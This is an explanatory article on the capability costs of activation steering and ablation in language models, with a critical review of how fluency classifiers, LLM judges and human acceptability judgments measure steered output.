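# Measuring what activation steering and ablation cost a language model

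## What activation interventions do and what they can cost

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation intervention changes those numbers partway through the calculation, which requires access to the model's internals. Steering adds something to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, while ablation removes something from them. Researchers use both for purposes such as making a model more honest, or switching off a behaviour to learn what depended on it. Neither method changes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, so the effect ends when the intervention stops.

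In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 model the claim that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for its opinion. Steering the model towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) produced a reply that called this a great idea. Steering it the other way produced an explanation of why a balanced diet matters. Both replies are in good English, but neither shows whether the model can still do arithmetic or answer factual questions correctly. A fluency score, a common check on steering, does not test that either.

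### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector: each one reads it, computes a result and adds that result back in. If h is a token's vector on entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

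h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that all the layers use and that does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

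An intervention at one layer also affects later layers. A vector added at layer 13 is present in the input to layer 14 and every layer after that, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens.

### Steering and directional ablation

Let h now stand for the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. Steering replaces it with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, sets how much of it to add. A negative α pushes the opposite way.

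Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along one chosen direction. With that direction written as r, a vector of length one,

h' = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. Because r has length one, this sum is how far h extends along r.

Researchers often find the direction by taking a difference in means. They average the model's activations over examples that show a behaviour and over examples that show its opposite, then subtract one average from the other. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, one matching the behaviour and one not, and recorded the activations at the letter. Pairing cancels what the two prompts share, but any other average difference between them remains in the vector. *Steering at the Source*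 (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) averaged over all the tokens of free-form replies that the model wrote under contrasting instructions about its personality. If the replies in one group are also longer or warmer in tone, the vector will partly reflect that difference.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two examples of a behaviour give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6), and two examples of its opposite give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is r = (0.6, 0.8).

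Suppose a new token has h = (2, 1). Steering with α = 0.5 adds (1.5, 2) and gives (3.5, 3). Ablation computes h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, then subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h, leaving (0.8, −0.6).

| | Vector | Component along r | Component at right angles to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Ablated | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.0 |

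Steering shifts each token vector it is applied to by the same amount (2.5 here), regardless of the vector's original value. Ablation removes only the vector's component along r, so a token with no such component is unchanged. The effect of ablating at a single layer may not last, because later layers can write along r again. The standard procedure, which *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes, therefore subtracts this component at every token position in every layer.

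### Why one push can affect many abilities

The last column of the table shows that neither operation changed anything at right angles to r. But in a real model, much of what matters has a component along r, so both operations can affect it.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data and found that a network can represent more features (properties of its input) than its vectors have dimensions. It does this by giving the features directions that are almost at right angles. Because the directions overlap slightly, activity in one feature looks like slight activity in others, which is called interference. In the example above, suppose that a later layer detects an unrelated feature by reading the first number of the vector. That number would be 2 in the unsteered model, 3.5 after steering and 0.8 after ablation. The researchers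 wrote that it was very unclear how far their findings carry over to large models.

Rescaling causes a separate problem. Models usually normalise a vector's size before passing it to each part of a layer. If the next layer scales the example vector to length one, the component at right angles to r is 0.45 without steering and 0.22 with it. Strong enough steering therefore shrinks everything else in the vector, including features that do not overlap with v.

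Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field, that changing one part of the space may alter other representations and lower a model's capabilities. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical question answering, provides some direct evidence. Steering along a direction common to several kinds of error made results worse by 12.1 percentage points. The study's explanation, that the direction shares space with the computation the task needs, fits this result, but a drop in score alone cannot establish it. Crowding is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that learned directions often changed behaviours other than the intended one, while random directions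 changed almost nothing.

### The choices that define an intervention

Two experiments can both be called "sycophancy steering" and still change a model in quite different ways. A usable description has to specify the intervention's layer, direction and strength, and the tokens it is applied to.

The best layer for steering varies between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to seven behaviours. Steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, but at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B.

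Strength is harder to compare across models, because the same α can be a large change in one model and a small one in another. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found that the residual-stream vector at the layer they steered had an average length of 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 403.3 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. An added vector of length 5 would be about half as long as the average vector in Llama and about 1% as long in Gemma.

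The choice of tokens can matter just as much. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Ong and colleagues steered every token of both prompt and reply. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last position, meaning the newest token at each step of generation. When they steered all positions instead, accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, fell from 0.80 to 0.36. Accuracy stayed flat with last-position steering at every strength they tried.

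Ablation shows the same sensitivity. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) had a model label film reviews as positive or negative, using only reviews it had already labelled correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas still cut accuracy by 18%, which means the model was storing a good deal of the sentiment at punctuation marks, and ablating only the emotive words would have missed this.

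Some methods use the activations to choose which tokens to change, but this can also reduce accuracy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that corrects only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of an honesty boundary. In Llama 3.3 70B, neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the method changed them too, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points. A second method in the study kept accuracy within about 3 points of the unsteered model's.

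### Capability cost

The measure for such losses is the capability cost:

capability cost = score of the unsteered model − score under the intervention

The task must be one that the intervention was not meant to change. The steered and unsteered runs use the same model, prompts and decoding settings (the rules for picking each next token), so they differ only in the intervention. The cost is positive when the score falls and negative when it rises.

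*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that feature steering, which adjusts individual features inside the model, achieved the intended change in behaviour but reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell from 66% to 46% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 87% to 73% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt kept accuracy at its normal level but changed behaviour less.

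A small drop in a test score still needs to be compared with how far the unsteered model scores above guessing. Panickssery and colleagues ran an early check on 570 MMLU questions, which they had cut down to two answer options each. The unsteered model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. Under steering the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and they concluded that steering had no significant effect. But guessing would score 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above guessing. Subtracting the hallucination vector, the worst case, removed 0.06 of that margin.

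A lower score also doesn't always mean that the model has lost an ability. Suppose a steered model is asked what two adults and three children pay if an adult ticket costs £12 and a child's ticket costs half as much. The answer is £42. The model could get no mark for its response and still be able to solve the problem.

- It may have declined to answer, because the researcher was steering it towards refusal. This is the target effect, turning up in a place where nobody wanted it.
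- It may have written "forty-two pounds" when the marking program was looking for digits, or explained itself at such length that it hit the word limit. This is an unintended change of style, and the reasoning may be perfectly sound.
- It may have worked through the problem and arrived at £36. If the unsteered model reliably gets such questions right, this points to a lost ability.

The accuracy score is zero in all of these cases. The film-review experiment is an example of the first. Its ablation was meant to remove sentiment, so the 38-point fall is the target effect, not a loss of capability. Style also causes practical problems with scoring. Bhandari and Wade had to rescore their mathematics results after finding a fault in the program that extracted the answers. Their test also marks unfinished replies as wrong, so they report the failure rate separately. Steering is especially likely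 to cause such problems, since the main side effect Ong and colleagues found was a shift between elaborate and terse replies.

### The abilities at issue

Reasoning is the ability to get from the given information to an answer through intermediate steps. The ticket question tests it.

Factuality is whether the model's statements about the world are true. For example, the correct answer to a test question about which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere is nitrogen. A model that has become less reliable might answer oxygen just as confidently.

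Instruction following is whether the reply does what the prompt asked. If the prompt asks for a description of the water cycle in exactly three sentences, without the word "rain", a reply of four accurate sentences fails.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) separately tested how several abilities were affected by activation capping, an intervention that limits the activations' component along one direction. It used 1,000 problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems) to test mathematics, 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro to test general knowledge, and the 541 prompts of IFEval to test instruction following. It also tested emotional intelligence.

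A small loss on one of these tests does not rule out a larger loss on another. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses within 3 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, school science and common sense. At those settings, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points. But the GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and in 42 of the 56 settings the result was too uncertain to establish a drop for that setting alone.

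## What fluency classifiers and judges score

Testing several abilities at every steering strength takes a lot of computing, so researchers often rely on a single score that takes less computing to decide when an intervention has gone too far. That score may come from a fluency classifier, a small model trained to rate how well-formed a text is, or from an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade another model's output. Studies use "fluency" to mean several different things, so what the score measures depends on the text being scored and on the classifier's training examples or the judge's instructions.

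### The sentences behind the classifier

One widely used fluency classifier was trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). Warstadt, Singh and Bowman built CoLA to test how much grammar neural networks learn (*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, 2018). They took 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including syntax textbooks, a reference work on verbs and a 1967 dissertation. Linguists invent such sentences to make a point about grammar, and they mark the ones that sound wrong. CoLA keeps those judgments where possible, labeling a sentence 1 if the linguist who published it judged it acceptable and 0 if not. About 70% of the sentences are labeled 1.

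"They can sing" and "She voted for herself" have the label 1. "Many evidence was provided" has the label 0, and so does "Kim persuaded it to rain", which breaks a rule about what one can persuade.

Warstadt and colleagues removed bad examples that could be spotted only with knowledge of the world, not of grammar. One was "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", which is odd only to someone who knows how long a fall takes. The classifier therefore had no examples to teach it to penalise false statements, and speakers can find a false sentence perfectly natural anyway.

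The labels are fairly reliable. Five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences and agreed with the labels 86.1% of the time on average. Their majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of this disagreement to scanning errors, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect.

### From a text to a number

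In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) further trained the language model RoBERTa-large to predict CoLA labels, then used it to check sentences that a program had rewritten in another style. They wanted a replacement for perplexity, which can be low for unnatural sentences made of common words.

For each text, the classifier produces two numbers, one for each label. Call them a for "acceptable" and u for "unacceptable". A standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

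score = e^a / (e^a + e^u)

If a = 2 and u = −1, the score is 0.95, which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text would be labeled 1 in CoLA. The score doesn't measure how good the writing is, because the training labels were only 0 or 1. A text that scores 0.99 is not necessarily better written than one that scores 0.96.

Krishna and colleagues used the classifier to make a yes-or-no decision about each sentence. To check it, they ran it on reference sentences by human writers. It passed 89.7% of those in a dataset of formal and informal English, but only 79.1% of those in a dataset of Shakespeare and modern paraphrases. They took this as confirmation that the classifier works, since it passed most of the sentences. But it rejected about one in five human sentences in the Shakespeare data, so steering a model towards an unusual style, such as archaic or very casual speech,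 can probably lower the score without any loss of fluency.

The evaluation also included a deliberately useless system, which either copied its input or returned a random sentence in the target style. On the formality data, 89.1% of its outputs passed the fluency check, nearly the same as for the human references.

The user cointegrated offers the classifier for download as *roberta-large-cola-krishna2020* and recommends it for machine-generated English sentences. Researchers should first score a few clearly good and bad sentences to confirm which of the two outputs means "acceptable".

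### Short examples and long replies

CoLA's sentences are short. Warstadt and colleagues print a random sample of ten, and the longest has 14 words. Linguists also simplify their examples to a single construction, so a bad sentence usually has one identifiable fault. A chatbot's reply, by contrast, may run to several paragraphs, with headings, lists and code.

A researcher can have the classifier score the whole reply at once, but nothing in CoLA shows how much one bad sentence among ten should count, or how to score two good sentences that contradict each other. Scoring each sentence separately and taking the average can hide a serious fault. If nine sentences score 0.99 and the tenth scores 0.10, the average is still 0.90. Reporting the lowest score as well helps, although scores for single sentences can't detect a contradiction between them.

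Length limits cause another problem. Most experiments cap the tokens in a reply, so many replies stop mid-sentence. Warstadt and colleagues turned the fragments in their sources into full sentences, so the classifier had little chance to learn that a fragment can be harmless. Comparing steered and unsteered replies under the same cap removes much of this effect, but not all of it if steering changes the length of replies, because more or fewer of them will then reach the cap.

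### A strength search that stops at disfluency

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) gave this classifier a central role in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They steered 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from five personality traits, including openness and agreeableness. They raised the steering strength α in whole steps, with no upper limit, until the text stopped being fluent, whereas earlier studies had tried only a few strengths.

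At each step the model answered questions about everyday situations. Its replies began with "I would" and could add at most 64 tokens, perhaps 50 words. The model also filled in a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. The search ended when any of these things happened:

- The mean fluency score of the replies fell below 95% of the unsteered model's mean.
- More than 5% of the replies scored below 90% of that unsteered mean.
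- The replies and the questionnaire answers both came out word for word the same at three steps in a row.

Unless they note otherwise, Blas and colleagues call a text fluent if it scores at least 0.95. This absolute threshold is easy to confuse with the first rule, but the stopping rules depend on how the unsteered model scores. The researchers used fluency filters of this kind to select the test questions and the statements from which they built the steering vectors.

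Suppose the unsteered mean is 0.96 and there are 200 replies. The mean may then fall to 0.912, and up to ten replies may score below 0.864. If ten replies scored zero and the other 190 stayed at 0.96, the mean would be exactly 0.912 and the search would continue. The third rule would not help, because it detects replies that have stopped changing from one step to the next, so only the fluency score can detect repetition within a reply.

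Blas and colleagues kept the step with the strongest effect on the trait among those that passed the fluency check, which favors strong pushes. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best setting for raising conscientiousness was α = 9. One unit of α was half the distance between the average activations for conscientious and unconscientious statements, so the push was 4.5 times that distance, and the replies still passed.

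During the search, a second classifier measured the trait, but it didn't receive the question either, so a reply that expressed the trait in good English but ignored the question could have scored highest. After the search, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received both the questions and the replies, but it scored the replies for personality, not accuracy.

The evidence on fluency itself is good. For each trait and direction in 13 of the models, Blas and colleagues tested ten strengths between zero and the best setting, this time without stopping early. They report only 32 disfluent steps across the 130 series, three quarters of them due to a single outlying reply, and conclude that the effect on fluency is negligible.

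That conclusion applies to very short replies, which leave little room for extended reasoning or contradiction. For essays and stories, they had to adjust α slightly by hand to keep the text fluent. Their steering expressed personality more strongly than a well-established prompting method in 11 of the 14 models, but they say they did not study its effects on other tasks, so how much it reduces capability is unknown.

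### A readable essay with the wrong plot

One of the longer texts is an essay that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about the Pixar film *Finding Nemo*. As the model wrote, Blas and colleagues steered it first towards conformity to feminine norms, then sadism, then conformity to masculine norms. They present the essay as an example of fluent steering.

Partway through the essay, the steered model describes Marlin as "a master of manipulation and control" who enjoys his son's suffering. The steering was meant to produce a cruel tone, but the prompt asked for an essay about the film, in which Marlin is an anxious and devoted father. A cruel writer could dwell on Nemo's fear and still get the plot right. An evaluation should therefore record the claim about Marlin as both a steering success and a factual error.

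Other mistakes have no obvious connection to any of the traits. Marlin's name changes to "Martin", and his rescuer is "a fish who is a diver". Steering may have caused these errors by making the model less capable, but an 8-billion-parameter model may also muddle a plot without steering. A researcher could check by having the unsteered model write a batch of essays from the same prompt and counting these kinds of error in the steered and unsteered essays.

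The essay also says, ungrammatically, that Marlin is "tasked with rescuing his son and bring him back home". A classifier trained on CoLA should give this sentence a lower score even though its plot detail is correct, but should not penalize a well-formed sentence about Marlin's sadism.

### Judges that rate fluency from 0 to 2

An LLM judge has much broader knowledge than a classifier trained on example sentences, but its instructions may not allow it to use that knowledge. In the *AxBench* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a model answers ordinary instructions while being steered towards a concept. The judge gives each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction's topic, and fluency. The fluency score is included because a model could otherwise do well with fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no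 sense.

The fluency judge receives only the reply. Its instructions are to ignore completeness, relevance, informativeness and coherence with any wider context. It gives a 0 to highly unnatural text, for example if it is incomprehensible or repetitive, a 1 to text with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and a 2 to text that is almost perfect. The judge writes a short explanation before the score, which Wu and colleagues found worked much better than asking for the score alone.

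Gemma 2 9B was asked to explain natural selection while being steered toward the concept of positive feelings and enjoyable experiences. One reply opened with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the participants, as if reviewing a conference. It scored 2 for fluency. Another reply, produced with steering too weak to bring in the concept, compared natural selection to children's games and explained that variation comes from random genetic mutations. It scored 1. That reply broke off in the middle of a list, which may have lowered its score, although the first reply broke off too.

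Later studies have changed this judge in ways that affect what it can detect. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) tells the judge not to penalise a reply for ending mid-sentence. It also shows the judge the prompt, but tells it to ignore whether the reply is on topic or does what the prompt asked. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defines fluency as correct English, while *Steerable by Design* (2026) defines it as coherent English. The conference review is correct English, but whether it counts as coherent depends on whether the judge is shown the question.

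Rating fluency in the same request as other qualities can affect the score, because a judge that notices an irrelevant reply might also lower the reply's fluency rating. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a separate request for each of its three ratings so that none can influence another.

The judge agreed with human raters only moderately well, about as well as they agreed with each other. Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 steered replies. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 among the people and 0.58 between the people and the judge, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Judges' ratings also vary from one run to the next. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of steering models away from toxic language, scored the same 250 texts three times with a similar fluency judge and found that 87.6% of the ratings matched.

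An average on a three-point scale also doesn't distinguish frequent minor faults from rarer severe ones. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 could mean that one reply in ten has become slightly awkward, or that one in twenty has become gibberish.

Fluency judges do detect severe damage. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used a judge like AxBench's on models that produce both text and images. At the steering strength with the largest effect on text, fluency had fallen to about three quarters of its unsteered level, and it collapsed at higher strengths. This drop can't be compared directly with the 95% limit that Blas and colleagues used, because the drop is measured on a 0-to-2 rating and the limit is a percentage of a classifier's probability.

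### Judges that rate coherence from 0 to 100

A judge that reads the question as well as the reply can also detect when the reply doesn't answer the question. The persona-vectors framework, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 for steering character traits, includes one that rates coherence from 0 to 100. Such a judge could give the conference review a lower score for failing to explain natural selection.

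Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reused this judge, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the rater, to compare steering methods at a coherence of 80. Their three target traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, meaning that the model makes things up. In Llama 3.1 8B, their best method reached an average trait score of 99.2 out of 100, so hallucination must have scored at least 97.6, even if the other two traits scored 100. Replies can therefore be full of invented facts and still average 80 for coherence. The missing 20 points might be a penalty for the inventions or for clumsy writing, and the coherence score alone isn't enough to tell which.

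The score can also fall when nothing has damaged the model. When Heyman and Vandeputte added formatting instructions, such as dividing a reply into sections, to the prompts of four unsteered models, coherence fell by between 1.8 and 9 points. In another test, steering was meant to make the model answer in a different language. The original judge's instructions required proper English, so they had to change them. Otherwise the judge could have scored successful steering as incoherence.

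The ticket question from the previous section, whose answer is £42, shows where these scores differ. Suppose a steered model replies that the adults pay £24, the children pay £18 and the total is £36. The reply is well-formed English, so the CoLA classifier should not score it low. AxBench's fluency judge could detect the wrong sum, but its instructions are to rate only fluency. If the reply gave only the total, the judge would have nothing to check it against. A coherence judge that is given the question could work out the right answer, but it might not do so because its task is to rate coherence.

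| Score | What it sees | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA classifier, 0 to 1 | The text alone | Whether the text is true or answers the question. CoLA's single sentences also give it no training in spotting contradictions between sentences. |
| AxBench fluency judge, 0, 1 or 2 | The reply alone | Whether the reply is on topic or follows the instruction. Errors of fact or logic may be visible, but fall outside its instructions. |
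| Fluency judge in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, 0, 1 or 2 | The prompt and the reply | No correct answer to compare with. It can see that a reply is off topic, but has instructions to ignore this. |
| Persona-vectors coherence judge, 0 to 100 | The question and the reply | No correct answer to compare with, so it can catch a false but sensible reply only from its own knowledge. |

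## What acceptability judgments capture and miss

A fluency score stands in for a person's reaction to a text. The CoLA classifier learned from sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and an LLM judge replaces a reader who rates how natural a reply sounds. Linguists have used such reactions as evidence for decades, and they have found nonsensical sentences that many people accept and grammatical sentences that almost everyone rejects. A classifier that copied human reactions perfectly would make the same mistakes.

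### Acceptability and grammaticality

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky published the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is nonsense, because ideas don't sleep and nothing can be both colorless and green. But it has the same structure as "Healthy young children sleep soundly", and English speakers recognise that structure. Reversing the words gives "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which no longer has it. Chomsky used the contrast to argue that a sentence can be grammatical without making sense.

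A sentence that follows those rules is grammatical. Speakers have the rules in their heads but can't inspect them, so they can't judge grammaticality directly. They can report acceptability, which is how good a sentence sounds. For this reason, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) avoid the common phrase "grammaticality judgment" in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*. They treat acceptability as the combined result of several factors, including grammaticality. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) compare it to brightness, loudness and pain, sensations that an experimenter can't measure directly and has to ask people to describe.

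A low rating is only indirect evidence that a sentence breaks a grammatical rule, because the sentence may instead be hard to follow or describe something absurd. Similarly, when a steered model's replies lose points for naturalness, its grammar may have become worse, or it may have started to write longer sentences or stranger content.

### How researchers collect judgments

Carson Schütze's book *The empirical base of linguistics*, first published in 1996, points out that linguists tested most of their theories against acceptability judgments without a systematic method for eliciting them. Experimenters now mostly use one of four methods.

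| Method | What the rater does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Calls a sentence natural or unnatural | Quick and easy to explain | A single answer shows no degrees |
| Likert scale | Picks a point on a fixed scale, often 1 to 7 | Shows roughly how large a difference is | People use the scale differently |
| Magnitude estimation | Gives a number relative to a reference sentence, such as 200 for one that sounds twice as good as a reference worth 100 | No upper limit | Slightly noisier than a fixed scale |
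| Forced choice | Picks the better of two sentences | Most sensitive to small differences | Shows little about their size |

Psychologists developed magnitude estimation for sensations, and it was meant to be more exact than a fixed scale. Sprouse and colleagues had participants practise by estimating the lengths of six lines before rating sentences. But earlier work by Sprouse had found that people don't use the reference sentence as a unit of measurement. They treat the task as a Likert scale without end points, and the extra freedom doesn't help it detect differences.

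The choice of rating scale matters less than one might expect if enough people rate each sentence. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) compares yes/no answers, ratings on a four-point scale and positions on a slider. The average ratings from any two of these methods correlated at 0.92 to 0.94. Each sentence had about 10 to 14 raters, so even yes/no answers produced a finely graded average. A single LLM judge that gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 produces only a coarse score for any one reply, though its average over hundreds of replies may be informative.

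### How reliable the judgments are

Many linguists used to judge their own example sentences, perhaps after asking a few colleagues. In *The need for quantitative methods in syntax and semantics research* (2010), Gibson and Fedorenko argued that this practice had led to unsound theories. They noted that there is typically one participant and one example sentence, that the researcher knows which answer would support the theory, and that the sentences read just before can affect the next judgment. A researcher who reads a handful of steered replies and judges them fluent works under much the same conditions.

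Sprouse and colleagues tested how often the informal method gives a different result from a proper experiment. Earlier comparisons had covered a few disputed examples, so they could not show how common such examples were. The researchers drew a random sample from the roughly 1,743 English judgments of this type that *Linguistic Inquiry* published between 2001 and 2010. They paired each sampled sentence marked as bad in the journal with a similar sentence that should sound better. Every pair had eight versions. In almost every pair, the two sentences in each version shared as many words as possible, so that vocabulary could not explain a preference.

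The study used 149 pairs after a duplicate was removed. Its 936 participants were not selected for linguistic training, and a third of them did each of three tasks: magnitude estimation, a seven-point scale and forced choice. Agreement with the published judgments ranged from 85% to 99%, depending on the task and the statistical test. The study's preferred estimate is 95%, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 5.6 percentage points. It comes from the forced-choice task, in which the results clearly matched the published judgments for 141 pairs, clearly reversed them for four and were unclear for four.

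FORRT's entry for the study in an online atlas of replications lists one replication, by Mahowald and colleagues in 2016, and marks it as successful. They also found that differences in acceptability within published sentence pairs range from very large to nonexistent. Relying on one expert's judgment probably does little harm when the difference is large. Small differences need to be tested in an experiment, and moderate steering is likely to produce them.

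The 95% agreement addresses only part of the criticism. As Sprouse and colleagues acknowledge, the two methods could agree and both be wrong, for instance if the same distraction misled linguists and everyone else. The figure also covers only judgments of how sentences sound. Their sample left out judgments about what a sentence means or whom a pronoun refers to, which together made up well over a third of the journal's English data.

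### Degrees of acceptability

In published work, linguists usually mark sentences as either good or bad, as CoLA's labels do. Lau and colleagues tested whether ordinary speakers' judgments also fall into two categories. To get sentences with faults ranging from minor to severe without choosing the faults themselves, they took English sentences of 8 to 25 words from the British National Corpus and used Google Translate to turn them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back. With the originals, this gave 2,500 sentences.

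One original sentence ended "their firepower was deadly" and had an average rating of 3.69 out of 4. After translation into Spanish and back, the firepower "was mortal", and the rating fell to 3.00. The versions translated through Norwegian and Chinese scored 2.40 and 1.79. The version translated through Japanese included "firepower they were fatal" and scored 1.18.

An average rating of 2.40 could come from some people finding the sentence perfect and others finding it hopeless. Lau and colleagues therefore checked individual ratings and found that single raters also often chose the middle of the slider. They might have done so just because the slider had a middle, so the researchers had people use the same slider to rate how odd or even a number was, and how fat or thin a person in a picture was. Raters hardly ever used the middle for numbers but often did for body weight, and the sentence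 ratings looked like the body weight ratings.

This is good evidence that acceptability comes in degrees, but it does not show that grammaticality does. A strict rule could still sort sentences into two groups, while differences in difficulty or plausibility make ratings vary within each group. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this. In a later reply to critics, *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, Lappin and Lau separate their claim about human judgments from the claim that language models can predict those judgments.

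The researchers also collected ratings for 100 examples from a syntax textbook. Many that the textbook classed as good had lower average ratings than some it classed as bad, even though people in earlier experiments had preferred the good sentence when they saw it beside its matching bad one. People can agree on which sentence in a pair is better even when the ratings of good and bad sentences overlap across unrelated examples. This is a reason to compare a steered reply with an unsteered reply to the same prompt, and to be wary of using one pass mark for all texts.

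### Sentences that sound better than they are

Linguists call "More people have been to Russia than I have" a comparative illusion because it sounds reasonable until readers try to say what it means. "More people have been to Russia than elephants have" compares the number of people with the number of elephants who have been there. The version with "I" would need a similar comparison, but "I" doesn't name a group that can be counted.

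Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues (2018), in *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion*, asked 64 participants to rate the acceptability of these sentences from 1 to 7. Illusions such as "More girls ate pizza than the boy did" averaged 3.33, while controls with a plural, such as "than boys did", averaged 5.82. The average for the illusions describes the ratings poorly, because they varied so widely. For the closest matches to the Russia sentence, participants chose "completely acceptable" nearly as often as "completely unacceptable", and also chose everything in between. Ratings of the controls were far more consistent.

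A second experiment, with 24 students, included "I" and "we" as well as "the boy" and "the boys". The illusions now averaged 4.62 and the controls 5.86. In both experiments, people gave higher ratings to sentences about repeatable activities, such as eating pizza, than to sentences about things that usually happen once, such as graduating from high school. The highest-rated illusions, which had a plural subject and a repeatable activity, reached 5.44. Wellwood and colleagues concluded that readers start to compare how often things happened, as in "People have been to Russia more than I have", and fail to notice that the rest of the sentence doesn't allow it.

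The illusion appeared even stronger in a much larger study, *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (Zhang, Wang and Shain, 2025), in which 494 people rated how natural sentences were. Their ratings showed no detectable difference between "More students have been to Russia than I have" and its acceptable control, while versions ending in "than the teacher has" scored far below their own control. But the control for the first sentence was "Many students have been to Russia more than I have", which is rather clumsy and was rated lower than the control for the "teacher" version. In the second experiment by Wellwood and colleagues, which used a simpler control, sentences with "I" averaged 4.56, well below that control. So part of the illusion's apparent strength probably comes from the sentence chosen for comparison.

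Zhang and colleagues checked that participants were paying attention by asking a question before each rating, such as whether the sentence mentioned students and Russia. Participants could answer if they had seen the words, without working out who had been to Russia more often or how many people had gone. The check therefore removed careless readers but did not test whether the others had understood the sentence.

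In a separate experiment, 199 people corrected the illusions with as few edits as possible. About 83% of their 5,970 corrections gave a plausible sentence, but their meanings differed. At least half compared how often people had done something, while many others compared how many people had done it. The researchers had told participants that the sentences were unnatural and reminded them that "more" can be about either events or individuals, which may have encouraged both answers. Even so, the result shows how people can find a sentence natural without agreeing on what it means.

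### Readers who repair what they read

Zhang and colleagues explain the illusion by supposing that readers treat a sentence as a possibly garbled message. A reader who sees the sentence s considers what the writer may have intended, i, and weighs each possibility by Bayes' rule:

P(i | s) ∝ P(i) × P(s | i)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(i) is how likely someone is to mean i in the first place, and P(s | i) is how likely i is to come out as s by mistake. Suppose one intended sentence has a probability of 0.003 and a 2% chance of turning into the sentence on the page, while another has a probability of 0.002 and a 1% chance. The products are 0.00006 and 0.00002, so the reader should favor the first meaning by three to one. These invented numbers illustrate why a small slip in a likely message is easy to miss.

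The researchers estimated the chance of garbling from the number of word changes people needed to correct each sentence. Sentences that needed fewer changes tended to have ratings closer to those of their controls, with a correlation of 0.49. This supports the explanation, although the number of changes clearly doesn't account for all of the variation.

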